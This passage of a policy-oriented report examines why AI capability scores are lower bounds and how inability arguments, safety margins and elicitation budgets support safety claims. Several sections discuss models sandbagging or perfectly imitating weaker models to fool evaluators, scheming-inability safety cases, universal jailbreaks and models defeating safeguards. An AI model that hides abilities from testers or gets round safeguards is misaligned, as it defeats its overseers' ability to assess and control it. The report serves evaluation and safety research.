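Let *R* be the range of setups available to the relevant attackers, and let *T* be the lowest score at which the model would be useful for the harm. The model is safe in this respect if *C(R)* < *T*. The evaluators know only that their own score is below the threshold, so *s* < *T*. The elicitation premise adds that *C(R)* ≤ *s*, which completes the argument:

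*C(R)* ≤ *s* < *T*.

The elicitation premise sets an upper limit on capability, but a lower bound is the opposite inequality, *s* ≤ *C(R)*. An evaluator who publishes the score with only the caveat that it is a lower bound has therefore not supported that premise.

The opposite conclusion, that a model's capability is at least *T*, doesn't depend on the elicitation premise. If *s* ≥ *T*, then *C(R)* ≥ *T* for any attacker who can reproduce the test setup, even if better setups remain untried. This doesn't establish that the model is dangerous in practice, because the test may be easier than a real attack.

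The necessity premise matters most when evaluators can't test the harm itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which test the dangerous action, from indirect ones, which test a skill that the action supposedly requires. For manipulation, an indirect argument might claim that the model plans too poorly to manipulate anyone. That argument fails if the model could manipulate people without planning well.

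Developers can include an inability argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

### What the Mythos Preview results support

Mythos Preview completed three attacks on The Last Ones in April 2026, which was enough to support AISI's conclusion that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. AISI had directed the model to attack and given it network access, so the conclusion covers what it can do under those conditions.

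The same version failed to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. If the operator of a power station had concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could not help anyone attack the station, the elicitation premise would have had little support, because AISI expected larger budgets to raise its scores and attackers with more money might have got further. The necessity premise would also have had little support, because an attacker who could get through the IT sections where the model got stuck, or who already had access to the control equipment, would not need the model for those sections.

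In May, a newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This supports the conclusion that the newer version is at least this capable, but it doesn't prove that the April test missed an existing ability. If the April version could have completed Cooling Tower with better elicitation, the elicitation premise was false. If the developer instead added the ability later, the premise could have been true in April, but the conclusion was out of date about a month later.

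Chance is another possible explanation, because AISI did not state how many attempts the April version made at Cooling Tower. A version with a true success rate of 30% would fail five independent attempts in a row about 17% of the time. To find out what had changed, AISI could have retested the April version with more attempts, a larger budget or a better scaffold, but it reported no such test.

The cause makes little difference to the operator of the power station. Both versions were called Claude Mythos Preview, and anyone who relied on the failure in April would have been wrong about the model by May. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can significantly change its estimates.

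*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a clearer example of poor elicitation. On a public security benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, which are faults that let a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The original 5% was a valid lower bound, but an inability argument based on it would have failed.

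### Is a failure still evidence?

A model's failure on a test can still be evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it.

Suppose that before the test, evaluators put the probability that the model has the capability at 30%. Here, having the capability means that some relevant attacker could bring it out. Let *q* be the chance that the test would reveal the capability if the model has it, and assume that a model without it never passes. Now imagine 1,000 models in this position, of which 300 have the capability. If *q* is 0.5, then 150 of the 300 pass and the other 150 fail, along with all 700 that lack the capability. So 150 of the 850 models that fail, or about 18%, have it anyway. In general,

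probability of the capability after a failure = 0.3(1 − *q*) / [0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7].

| Chance that the test would reveal the capability (*q*) | Probability that the model has it after failing |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0 | 30% |

If *q* is 0, the evaluators learn nothing from a failure, because the model would have failed either way. If they have no idea what *q* is, they can conclude only that the probability is between 0% and 30%. Treating every value of *q* as equally likely and using the average of 0.5 gives 18%, but this figure depends largely on that assumption. Even with a good test, the remaining probability may be too high if the potential harm is severe. Bringing it below 1% would require *q* to be about 0.98.

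More tests help only if they don't share a weakness. If each test has an independent 50% chance of revealing the capability, the probability that the model has it falls from 18% after one failure to about 10% after two and 3% after four. But if there is a 50% chance that a weakness common to all the tests, such as a poor scaffold, hides the capability every time, no number of failures can bring the probability below 18%.

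The starting probability matters too. With *q* at 0.5, a failure reduces a 5% probability to under 3%, but a 70% probability only to 54%. This helps to explain why AISI accepted some inability arguments in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI*, published that August, said that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability evaluations sufficed. In December 2024, AISI wrote that an inability argument was good for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in the argument should fall as results approached a danger threshold. These statements are about a method of argument, so they don't conflict with the disclaimer in that month's o1 report, which concerned what readers could infer from one set of tests.

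The calculation also assumes no false positives. If a model without the capability passes 10% of the time, perhaps by guessing or cheating, the probability that a model has the capability after failing rises slightly, from 18% to 19% when *q* is 0.5. If a model is equally likely to pass with or without the capability, the result doesn't change the probability that it has the capability.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model is likely to be safe if it fails a test for a dangerous capability, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a non-expert build a biological weapon.

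This is compatible with the lower-bound caveat. A model that still can't answer basic biology questions after thorough elicitation probably can't guide someone through a much harder biological task. In that case, the test is easy, the harm requires the skill, and *q* is high. Righetti's view is much less persuasive when the tasks are nearly as hard as the harm, or when the evaluators have only briefly tried to elicit the model's best performance.

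### The critics' case

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, mainly because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. They add that a model may fail a task but acquire the missing skill from information it receives while working. A low score on each component of a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

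*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes an exception for misuse. For current models, evaluators need only do better than the attackers, which they could in principle do with advantages that attackers lack. Its example is that evaluators can fine-tune the model and use a version that does not refuse requests, while the public gets only monitored access. A test with these advantages could produce a score above *C(R)*, because the attackers' range would not include the evaluators' setup. The score would then be an upper bound for those attackers, as the elicitation premise requires.

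But Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would miss important threats or fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. The evaluators' advantage also depends on computer security, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can fine-tune it too. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state. Evaluators have little way of knowing what a state can do, they say, because that information is secret.

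The argument is harder to make about a model that might cause harm on its own. Evaluators then have to compare their results with what the model could do if it used its abilities fully, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify a claim that evaluators had elicited all of those abilities. Fine-tuning might stop a model from hiding a known skill, but it requires examples of success, which evaluators don't have for a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered.

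*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) similarly describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The word "yet" leaves open whether better tests could do so.

OpenAI had described its own safety tests of o1 as a lower bound on potential risks. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, published in December 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, put the objection more bluntly, replying that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. He was criticising OpenAI's tests, not AISI's, but his point applies to any developer that treats a low score as grounds for release.

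Mowshowitz had particular reasons to distrust OpenAI's low scores. The company had run many of the tests on an earlier version of o1 than the one it released. METR, which tested o1 separately, estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Mowshowitz worried that a developer could one day release a model and only later discover, after modest improvements to the agent, that it had a seriously dangerous capability.

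*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) extends the argument to models that deliberately conceal their abilities. Suppose a model can tell two kinds of input apart but the evaluator can't. The model can answer as though they were the same, and the evaluator will see what a weaker model would have produced. If instead the evaluator can tell the inputs apart but the model can't, the model has to treat them alike, and the evaluator can detect the mistake. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but not that it doesn't.

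Therefore, even a more perceptive evaluator cannot detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behavioural tests must assume that the model cooperated.

This result is about what is possible, so it doesn't give the probability that a model is hiding something. The proof also allows the model to produce any pattern of answers consistent with what it perceives, whether or not the model could work out the right pattern. AISI has not reported any model underperforming on purpose without being told to. For misuse, where the attacker also has to get the model to cooperate, ordinary under-elicitation is the more immediate problem.

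### Limiting the claim to a particular attacker

An inability argument is easier to defend when its range *R* is small. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could build such an argument for cyber misuse. Four of the seven authors worked at the institute and three at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper presents the template as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety.

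The developer first describes specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a more skilled "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer should test at least the easiest threats. If the model can't help with those, the template treats harder ones as unlikely to be a serious concern.

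Next, the developer chooses test tasks to represent each threat. For the non-expert, these are capture-the-flag challenges on finding and exploiting weaknesses. Evaluators set the danger threshold by estimating how non-experts and apprentices would score without the model, ideally by testing people. They then test the model in different ways, such as letting a person consult it or running it as an agent.

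Finally, the developer has to show that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. Goemans and colleagues divide this into two claims, that the evaluators made enough effort and that the model did not sandbag. The effort required depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. The strongest standard requires evaluators to use tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and to keep improving the elicitation until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. Independent reviewers should examine the transcripts and the record of this work.

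The template therefore replaces a claim about every possible setup with a claim about what a named attacker could do. It also lists ways that claim could fail, called defeaters. For example, attackers may keep their best techniques secret, and a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to use for fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for such cases. They assume that insufficient effort and sandbagging cover all the main causes of under-elicitation.

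Testing the easiest threats first can also mislead. AISI has observed that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail on a threat that experts rank as easy but succeed on one they rank as difficult. The necessity premise has to hold for the model's strengths, which may differ from a person's.

### Limiting the budget and the period

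An evaluator can't justify a small token budget merely by saying that the threat comes from amateurs. In AISI's March 2026 study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which many technical non-experts could afford. They could also download a scaffold that someone else had built.

Suppose a developer claims that no amateur with $1,000 could use a model to break into a certain kind of system. If each attempt cost $10, the attacker could make 100. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. An evaluator who made only ten attempts would see none succeed about 90% of the time. To support the claim, the evaluators would have to spend as much as the attacker could, or show by some other method that the chance of success on each attempt was much smaller.

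AISI's July 2026 results on compute mean, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), that people should always consider the compute budget when interpreting estimates of a model's cyber risk. Stating the budget makes a safety claim more precise, but the claim still doesn't apply to an attacker with a larger budget.

The claim also needs an end date, even if the model doesn't change. Someone may build a better scaffold, or a price cut may let attackers buy more tokens with the same money. Either would add setups to *R*, so *C(R)* can rise after the evaluation ends.

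Many developers also rely on today's tests to cover models they have yet to build. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and assume they will have time to respond. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this could fail if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than the interval between tests, or if both appear at once. A new elicitation method could produce such a jump without any new training.

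To handle unforeseen harms, Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor how people use the model after release, revise the safety case when new risks emerge, and be ready to take the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer reacts, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Once people have downloaded their own copies of a model, the developer cannot in practice take it offline, so an inability argument for an open model has to cover a much longer period and attackers who can fine-tune it.

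### Leaving a margin

Evaluators can also allow for under-elicitation by acting before a score reaches the level they consider dangerous. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart by proposing that people treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. Barnett and Thiergart themselves recommend setting red lines much more cautiously than reliable tests would require, and committing to stop development when a model crosses one.

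If *m* is the margin, the evaluators accept the model only when *s* + *m* < *T*, where *s* is the score and *T* is the danger threshold. This rule is sufficient if attackers can raise the score by no more than *m*. With a score of 20% and a threshold of 60%, a model would pass with a margin of 30 points. But Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points in a single attempt, more than twice that margin. Choosing a margin therefore requires judging how far the score is below the ceiling, even if nobody states that judgement as an estimate.

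A margin can be useful even when that distance is uncertain, because a lower pass mark makes the test more likely to detect a dangerous model. In the earlier example, suppose that a stricter rule raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 but also flags 20% of the models that lack the capability. Among the models that the test doesn't flag, the share with the capability falls from about 18% to 5%. But the rule flags 41% of all models, about a third of them wrongly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with releasing a dangerous model.

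Developers may also express the margin as time or training effort. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a buffer in months, or in "effective compute", a measure of how much training has improved a model's capabilities. Evaluators then look for evidence that the model is at least that far from the danger threshold. Such a buffer mainly protects against progress between tests. If the first test badly understates what the model can do, the buffer may already be used up.

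### Adding safeguards

A developer can also argue that a model's safeguards would stop attackers from getting a dangerous capability out of its public version. AISI expected developers to need this argument for more capable systems, and it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse in June 2025, according to its list of posts, *Safety Cases*.

Safeguards can greatly reduce the risk that remains after a model fails a capability test. If there is an 18% chance that the model has the capability and a 10% chance that an attacker could defeat the safeguards, the chance of both is 1.8%, provided the two are independent. They may not be independent, because an attacker skilled enough to build a better scaffold may also be better at getting past safeguards.

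The developer has to test the safeguards separately. A failed search for a jailbreak is the same kind of evidence as a failed capability test, because a better search might have succeeded. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the institute wrote that trusting this kind of evidence requires a positive argument that the search was reliable. For example, the people trying to break the safeguards should be skilled and have a good incentive to succeed. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, which is a reason not to assume that safeguards will hold.

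Safeguards don't remove the need for an inability argument either. AISI pointed out that a case based on safeguards against misuse still has to claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A model that capable might defeat the safeguards itself.

### An inability argument under review

Google DeepMind published an inability argument about the risk that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro would secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. It argued that severe harm would require the model to have both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that the model's results on test tasks showed it lacked them.

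Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the same comparison as in the probability example, but they rated the strength of the evidence in words.

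They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the stronger claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in actual use. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. So the failures were evidence of inability, but much weaker evidence of inability in the real world than on the tests.

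The reviewers gave no numerical probabilities in their main findings because the estimates were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had similar difficulty quantifying an inability argument about cyber misuse. In effect, both groups lacked a reliable value for *q*. Goemans and colleagues' template avoids the problem by treating each claim as true or false, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

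The reviewers also challenged the necessity premise, citing two accidents in which a single accepted change caused enormous damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. These cases suggest that a model with access to an important system might cause severe harm even if it isn't very good at hiding its actions. Better elicitation in the stealth tests would not address this objection.

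Another problem was how long the conclusion would remain valid. The argument relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are trying to improve because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to include a description of the observed behaviour that would invalidate it.

They had set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's likely bias, and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They also did not know whether the company had used the argument in a release decision or had published it only as research. Even so, their main objection applies more widely. They argued that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance when a wrong decision could cause severe harm.

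The inability argument can still have a smaller role. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) includes Google DeepMind's argument in a larger example safety case, as a confidence-building measure alongside other controls. It repeats the finding that the test results gave only weak support for the stronger claims, and notes that this part of the case will be deleted.

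## Can the distance between a score and the ceiling be estimated?

Evaluators can estimate part of the distance. They have reasonable ways to work out how much a larger token budget would add in a scaffold they have already tested, but much weaker ways to predict the effect of a better scaffold or fine-tuning. As before, let *d* = *C(R)* − *s* be the distance. A lower bound becomes quantified when evaluators add an estimate of *d* or an upper limit *u* on it, so that

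*s* ≤ *C(R)* ≤ *s* + *u*

with a stated level of confidence.

### Checking for a plateau

The simplest method is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" in a similar way, by checking whether more compute still expands the set of tasks a model can solve at all. Below such a budget, a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

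Even when a budget is large enough to show a model's reach, meaning which tasks it can solve, the score may understate how reliably the model can solve them. If a model solves a task in two of five attempts at one budget and in four of five at a larger one, its score doubles but its reach stays the same.

A plateau also gives an upper limit on what more compute would add, provided the curve doesn't start rising again. If growth stayed below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, the rate that McFadyen and colleagues count as weak, going from 50 million tokens to 5 billion would add less than 2 points.

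Showing that a score grows by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget takes many attempts. The narrow cyber suite in their paper has 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model. A rate of 1 point per tenfold increase is about 0.3 points per doubling, or one attempt in 355. Suppose none of the 355 attempts succeeded during the last doubling of the budget. Even if the attempts were independent, the true gain could still be about 0.8 points at the one-sided 95% level, or 2.8 points per tenfold increase. So a flat curve from this many attempts would not prove that growth was below 1 point per tenfold increase.

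In a review of capability metrics, METR points out that the score at a plateau is undefined if the curve never flattens, and that the method assumes diminishing returns to compute. That assumption fails on the cyber range The Last Ones, because no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Even a well-established plateau shows only that more compute would add little in the same setup. McFadyen and colleagues describe weak growth as a property of their protocol, and a different scaffold or set of tools might change the result. On HealthBench, larger compute budgets added almost nothing, but letting models submit more than one answer raised the success rate by 14 percentage points.

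The gain from a new scaffold depends partly on who builds it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models wrote scaffolds for a fixed model, GPT-5.4-mini. The best scaffold greatly improved its accuracy on 3,900 questions and tasks. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself also helped, but the highest scores required a stronger model to write the scaffold. If this holds generally, the ceiling of an old model can rise whenever a developer releases a better one, and evaluators could not predict the rise from a plateau in the old model's curve.

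### Extrapolating from cheaper runs

Evaluators who can't run a test until scores plateau may try to predict the rest of the curve. In a March 2026 post, AISI suggested extrapolating from observed curves as one way to estimate the results of long runs from short ones. The post's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, shows how much an extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve.

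On a logarithmic scale, continuing the straight line at 5.4 points per doubling gives about 35% at 100 million tokens. Reaching 1 billion tokens takes about 4.3 doublings from 50 million, which gives 30 + 4.3 × 5.4, or about 53%. Other curves pass through the same two points:

| Shape of the curve | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 50 million | 30% | 30% |
| Straight line on a logarithmic scale | 35% | 53% |
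| S-shaped (logistic) curve | 40% | 75% |
| Power law | 44% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

The straight line can't be right everywhere either. It falls to zero at about 1 million tokens, where a real agent might still solve a few easy tasks.

The slope at any budget depends on how many attempts need roughly that many tokens to succeed. The line stays straight only if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of new successes. It flattens if the model can't complete most of the remaining tasks at any budget, and steepens if many of them need slightly more tokens than the evaluators allowed. For instance, a suite with a cluster of ten-hour tasks could produce a slow rise followed by a steep one.

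There is some evidence that the curves flatten over long ranges. *When Agents Slow Down* reports that coding agents kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but the gain from each further tenfold increase eventually shrank. A straight line through the earlier results would have overestimated the later ones. However, these curves show ratings of the agents' best solutions, and success rates could behave differently.

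The way the curve is measured can also mislead evaluators. They can take all the points from one long run or do separate runs with different limits. METR warns that the two methods are comparable only if an agent's actions don't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million exploring, while one told it has only 2 million will start on the task at once. The early part of the long run would then understate what the agent can do with 2 million tokens, and make the curve look steeper than it is.

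### How well do such forecasts work?

AISI said in July 2026 that it was developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, and listed as an open question whether this was possible. Tests by other researchers have had mixed results.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether language models could predict how another model's training run would go after seeing the first 20% of it. The paper then applied the same approach to AI agents doing research. For a single agent run, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the score would stay where it was. When the forecaster considered several runs of each task together, it ranked the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come (rank correlation 0.72). Evaluators could use this ranking to decide which tasks deserve a larger budget, but not to predict the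 scores themselves.

Forecasts are easier for repeated independent attempts, because evaluators only have to estimate the success rate of a single attempt. That rate is hard to estimate for tasks the model has never solved. A model with a 5% success rate on a task will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. After ten failures, evaluators can't tell whether the model succeeds rarely or can't do the task at all.

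*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a partial solution that uses information from other tasks. The method estimates a model's general ability from its results on easy questions, then uses that estimate to predict how much repeated attempts will improve its results on harder ones. The predictions had a consistently low average error. The method relies on ability carrying over from easy questions to hard ones, which is less certain for a long attack in which an agent has to recover from its own mistakes.

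Measuring a whole curve precisely takes a lot of data, even without extrapolation. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied curves that show accuracy against the budget, meaning the number of answers a model generates before a checker picks one. With a standard design, an evaluator would need 192,000 answers to 100 questions to be 95% confident that the curve was within about 3 points of the truth at all 64 budgets. The curve has to be accurate at every budget because someone who sees all of it before choosing a budget may pick a point that looks good by chance. If each answer were an agent attempt costing $10, the design would cost $1.92 million. Sarkar and Baichoo show that evaluators can avoid much of this cost by returning to the same questions, since about three quarters of the variation at the largest budget came from differences between questions.

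These methods all concern compute. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) think forecasting is especially promising for gains from compute, because researchers have begun to find regular patterns in them. They also think that gains from scaffolds and similar additions are harder to extrapolate, and that it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on any such forecast.

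### Where the figure of 5 to 20 times comes from

If evaluators can't forecast the gain from better elicitation, they could set a safety margin based on past gains. When AISI described its elicitation protocol in 2025, it wrote that, according to research, elicitation can improve performance about as much as "increasing training compute between five and twenty times".

The figure goes back to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The original papers on these techniques used different tests, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the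 technique.

The gain from giving a model tools can be expressed as the increase in training compute that would improve its scores by the same amount. For example, Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3, a much larger model without those tools, on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's training had used 20 times as much compute, so the gain from the tools on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

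Many of the paper's figures are therefore lower bounds too. Davidson and colleagues wrote that most of the techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, described these as gains equivalent to "5 to 20x more compute", and AISI's wording is similar. The paper doesn't support treating 20 as the most that elicitation can add, although a reader could easily take either wording that way.

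The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the data for each technique from a single paper. They warned that researchers may choose tests on which their own technique does well, and that a gain can look enormous because more training barely helps on a particular test. They calculated a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on a set of mathematics problems, and called some of the figures in that group implausibly high. They had little data on agents. They couldn't calculate a gain for two of the scaffolding methods, and for a third they found a gain of more than 10 on a set of programming problems, at roughly 80 times the usual running cost.

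Multiplying the gains from several techniques would probably overstate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as a user adds more techniques to the same task, but lacked the data to check.

To convert a compute-equivalent gain into percentage points, evaluators need to know how scores on their own test rise with training compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, then a factor of 5 is worth 14 points and a factor of 20 is worth 26. If a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same factors are worth about 3.5 and 6.5 points. The institute doesn't train frontier models, so it would have to estimate this relationship by comparing models that differ in many ways besides training compute.

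The baseline has also changed since the paper, which measured gains over models that lacked the technique in question. Evaluators now routinely give agents tools and let them reason step by step, so the agents' scores already include part of the gain. Applying the full factor to one of the institute's agent scores would count that part twice. However, newer models may gain more from complex scaffolds than the models of 2023 did.

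Compute alone could account for a margin of this size. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute when running a model can make up for about a tenfold cut in training compute. At that rate, the institute's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be equivalent to using 4 to 20 times more training compute, even without a better scaffold. The comparison is rough because MIRI's example is a set of science questions, and beyond a certain point extra compute at run time can no longer substitute for training compute.

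No better figure seems to have replaced the original. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, found too little data for a forecast and called for experiments on tests of dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Goemans, Altman and colleagues still relied on the 2023 paper for the size of such gains, but quoted a factor of 1,000 for specialised data. Two readings of the same paper can therefore differ by a factor of 50 or more, which is a good reason not to base a margin on either.

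Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer and gave a 2023 Anthropic rule as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks. A rule like this makes the test more cautious by a known amount, but that amount reflects a judgement about how far elicitation could improve, not a measurement.

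### Fine-tuning and planted abilities

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than prompting. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million; 1% of that is $500,000, and 0.01% is $5,000.

Researchers can estimate how much an elicitation method misses by testing it on a model whose real ability they know. They train a capable model to do badly under ordinary conditions, then measure how much of the lost performance the method recovers. Suppose a model scored 60% before this training and 20% after it. Better prompts that raised the score to 30% would recover a quarter of the hidden 40 points, while fine-tuning that raised it to 58% would recover 95%.

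Taylor and colleagues' results on sandbagging, where training worked and prompts did not, fit this pattern. So when a model is hiding an ability, a fine-tuned score is probably closer to the ceiling than a prompted one.

The recovery rate may not apply to ordinary models. A small amount of training may be enough to restore an ability that researchers have hidden, because the ability was complete before they hid it. The same training may not work on a model that has never combined its skills in the right way, and evaluators have no original score to compare that model with.

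Fine-tuning can also add abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes existing behaviour more likely from training that expands what a model can do. The training method alone doesn't show which has happened. Training on good examples can teach a model things it would not have produced on its own, while training by trial and error may only strengthen what it already does.

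The distinction doesn't matter if the relevant attackers can fine-tune the model, because the fine-tuned score is then a lower bound on their ceiling. If they can't fine-tune it, the score can help set an upper limit, provided the evaluators' training was at least as effective as any scaffold the attackers might build.

### Modelling the attacker

Much of the uncertainty comes from trying to find the best result anyone could ever get. Goemans, Altman and colleagues call that absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. AISI's protocol similarly uses elicitation experiments to represent different kinds of attacker.

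If the attacker is a criminal group with $10,000, a month and a publicly available scaffold, evaluators can spend $10,000 running the model with the same scaffold and measure what it achieves, rather than forecast it. They still have to allow for luck and for any improvements the group makes, but they don't need to guess what the model would achieve with 1 billion tokens per attempt if the group couldn't afford enough attempts of that size to matter.

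The developer's service may also set a limit. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select, and that evaluators test dangerous capabilities at that budget. But the declared budget would apply to a single call to the model, and an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task. A developer also can't limit what people do with a model they have downloaded.

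The accuracy of an attacker model is limited by what the evaluators know about the attackers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues write that in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Evaluators who had assumed that attackers would use the standard version would have set *R* too narrowly. Outsiders would also struggle to measure how much a state's secret data would improve a model.

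### Cost per success as a practical limit

Cost per success, the measure that Irregular proposed, expresses the result in money. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is

*V* = *c* / *p*,

assuming that the attacker can keep making independent attempts. At $10 an attempt, a success rate of 30% gives a cost of about $33, and a rate of 0.1% gives $10,000.

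An attacker with less money than the expected cost per success, *V*, may still succeed by luck. With a total budget of *M*, the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−*M*/*V*) when *p*, the chance of success per attempt, is small. To keep the chance below 5%, *V* has to be at least roughly 20 times the attacker's budget.

For an attacker with $1,000, the cost per success would therefore have to be at least about $20,000, or a success rate of at most 0.05% per $10 attempt. To establish this with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 6,000 failures in a row, which would cost $60,000. Evaluators could afford this for one important task but not for a whole suite, and the testing would have to cover every scaffold the attacker might use.

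Even a modest number of failures supports a weak numerical claim. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at $10 each, evaluators can be 95% confident that its cost per success in that setup is above roughly $330.

### What a report would have to state

Yang and colleagues define the gain from extra compute only for a stated model, method, set of tasks, environment, scaffold and budget, together with the information the model can see. A quantified bound needs the same details and several more:

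- the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, and the rule for scoring a success
- the scaffold, the limit on each attempt, the number of attempts, and the tokens and money the agents actually used
- the range *R*, described as an attacker with a certain amount of skill, money and time, including whether that attacker can fine-tune the model
- the capability curve, with its margin of error and its slope at the largest budget
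- an estimate of the distance to the ceiling, or an upper limit on it, with a level of confidence
- how much of that distance comes from compute, how much from better scaffolds and how much from fine-tuning
- how the evaluators arrived at these figures, and how accurate the same method was for earlier models
- a date after which the estimate no longer applies, and any event that would end it sooner, such as a large price cut.

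For an imaginary model, the result might read: "The model succeeded in 30% of attempts with 50 million tokens. We are 90% confident that an attacker with $10,000 and no ability to fine-tune the model could not exceed 55% in the next six months. Our forecasts for five earlier models were wrong by at most 8 percentage points."

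## How does the caveat reach ministers, Parliament and the public?

In the Trends Report, AISI warned that it might be underestimating what models can do. This warning is missing from the three short documents in which the government and the institute presented the report to the public. The cautions those documents do include are mostly that a model may achieve less in the real world than in a test. Someone who read only the short documents could easily conclude that any error in the scores made them too high.

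### The Trends Report and its summaries

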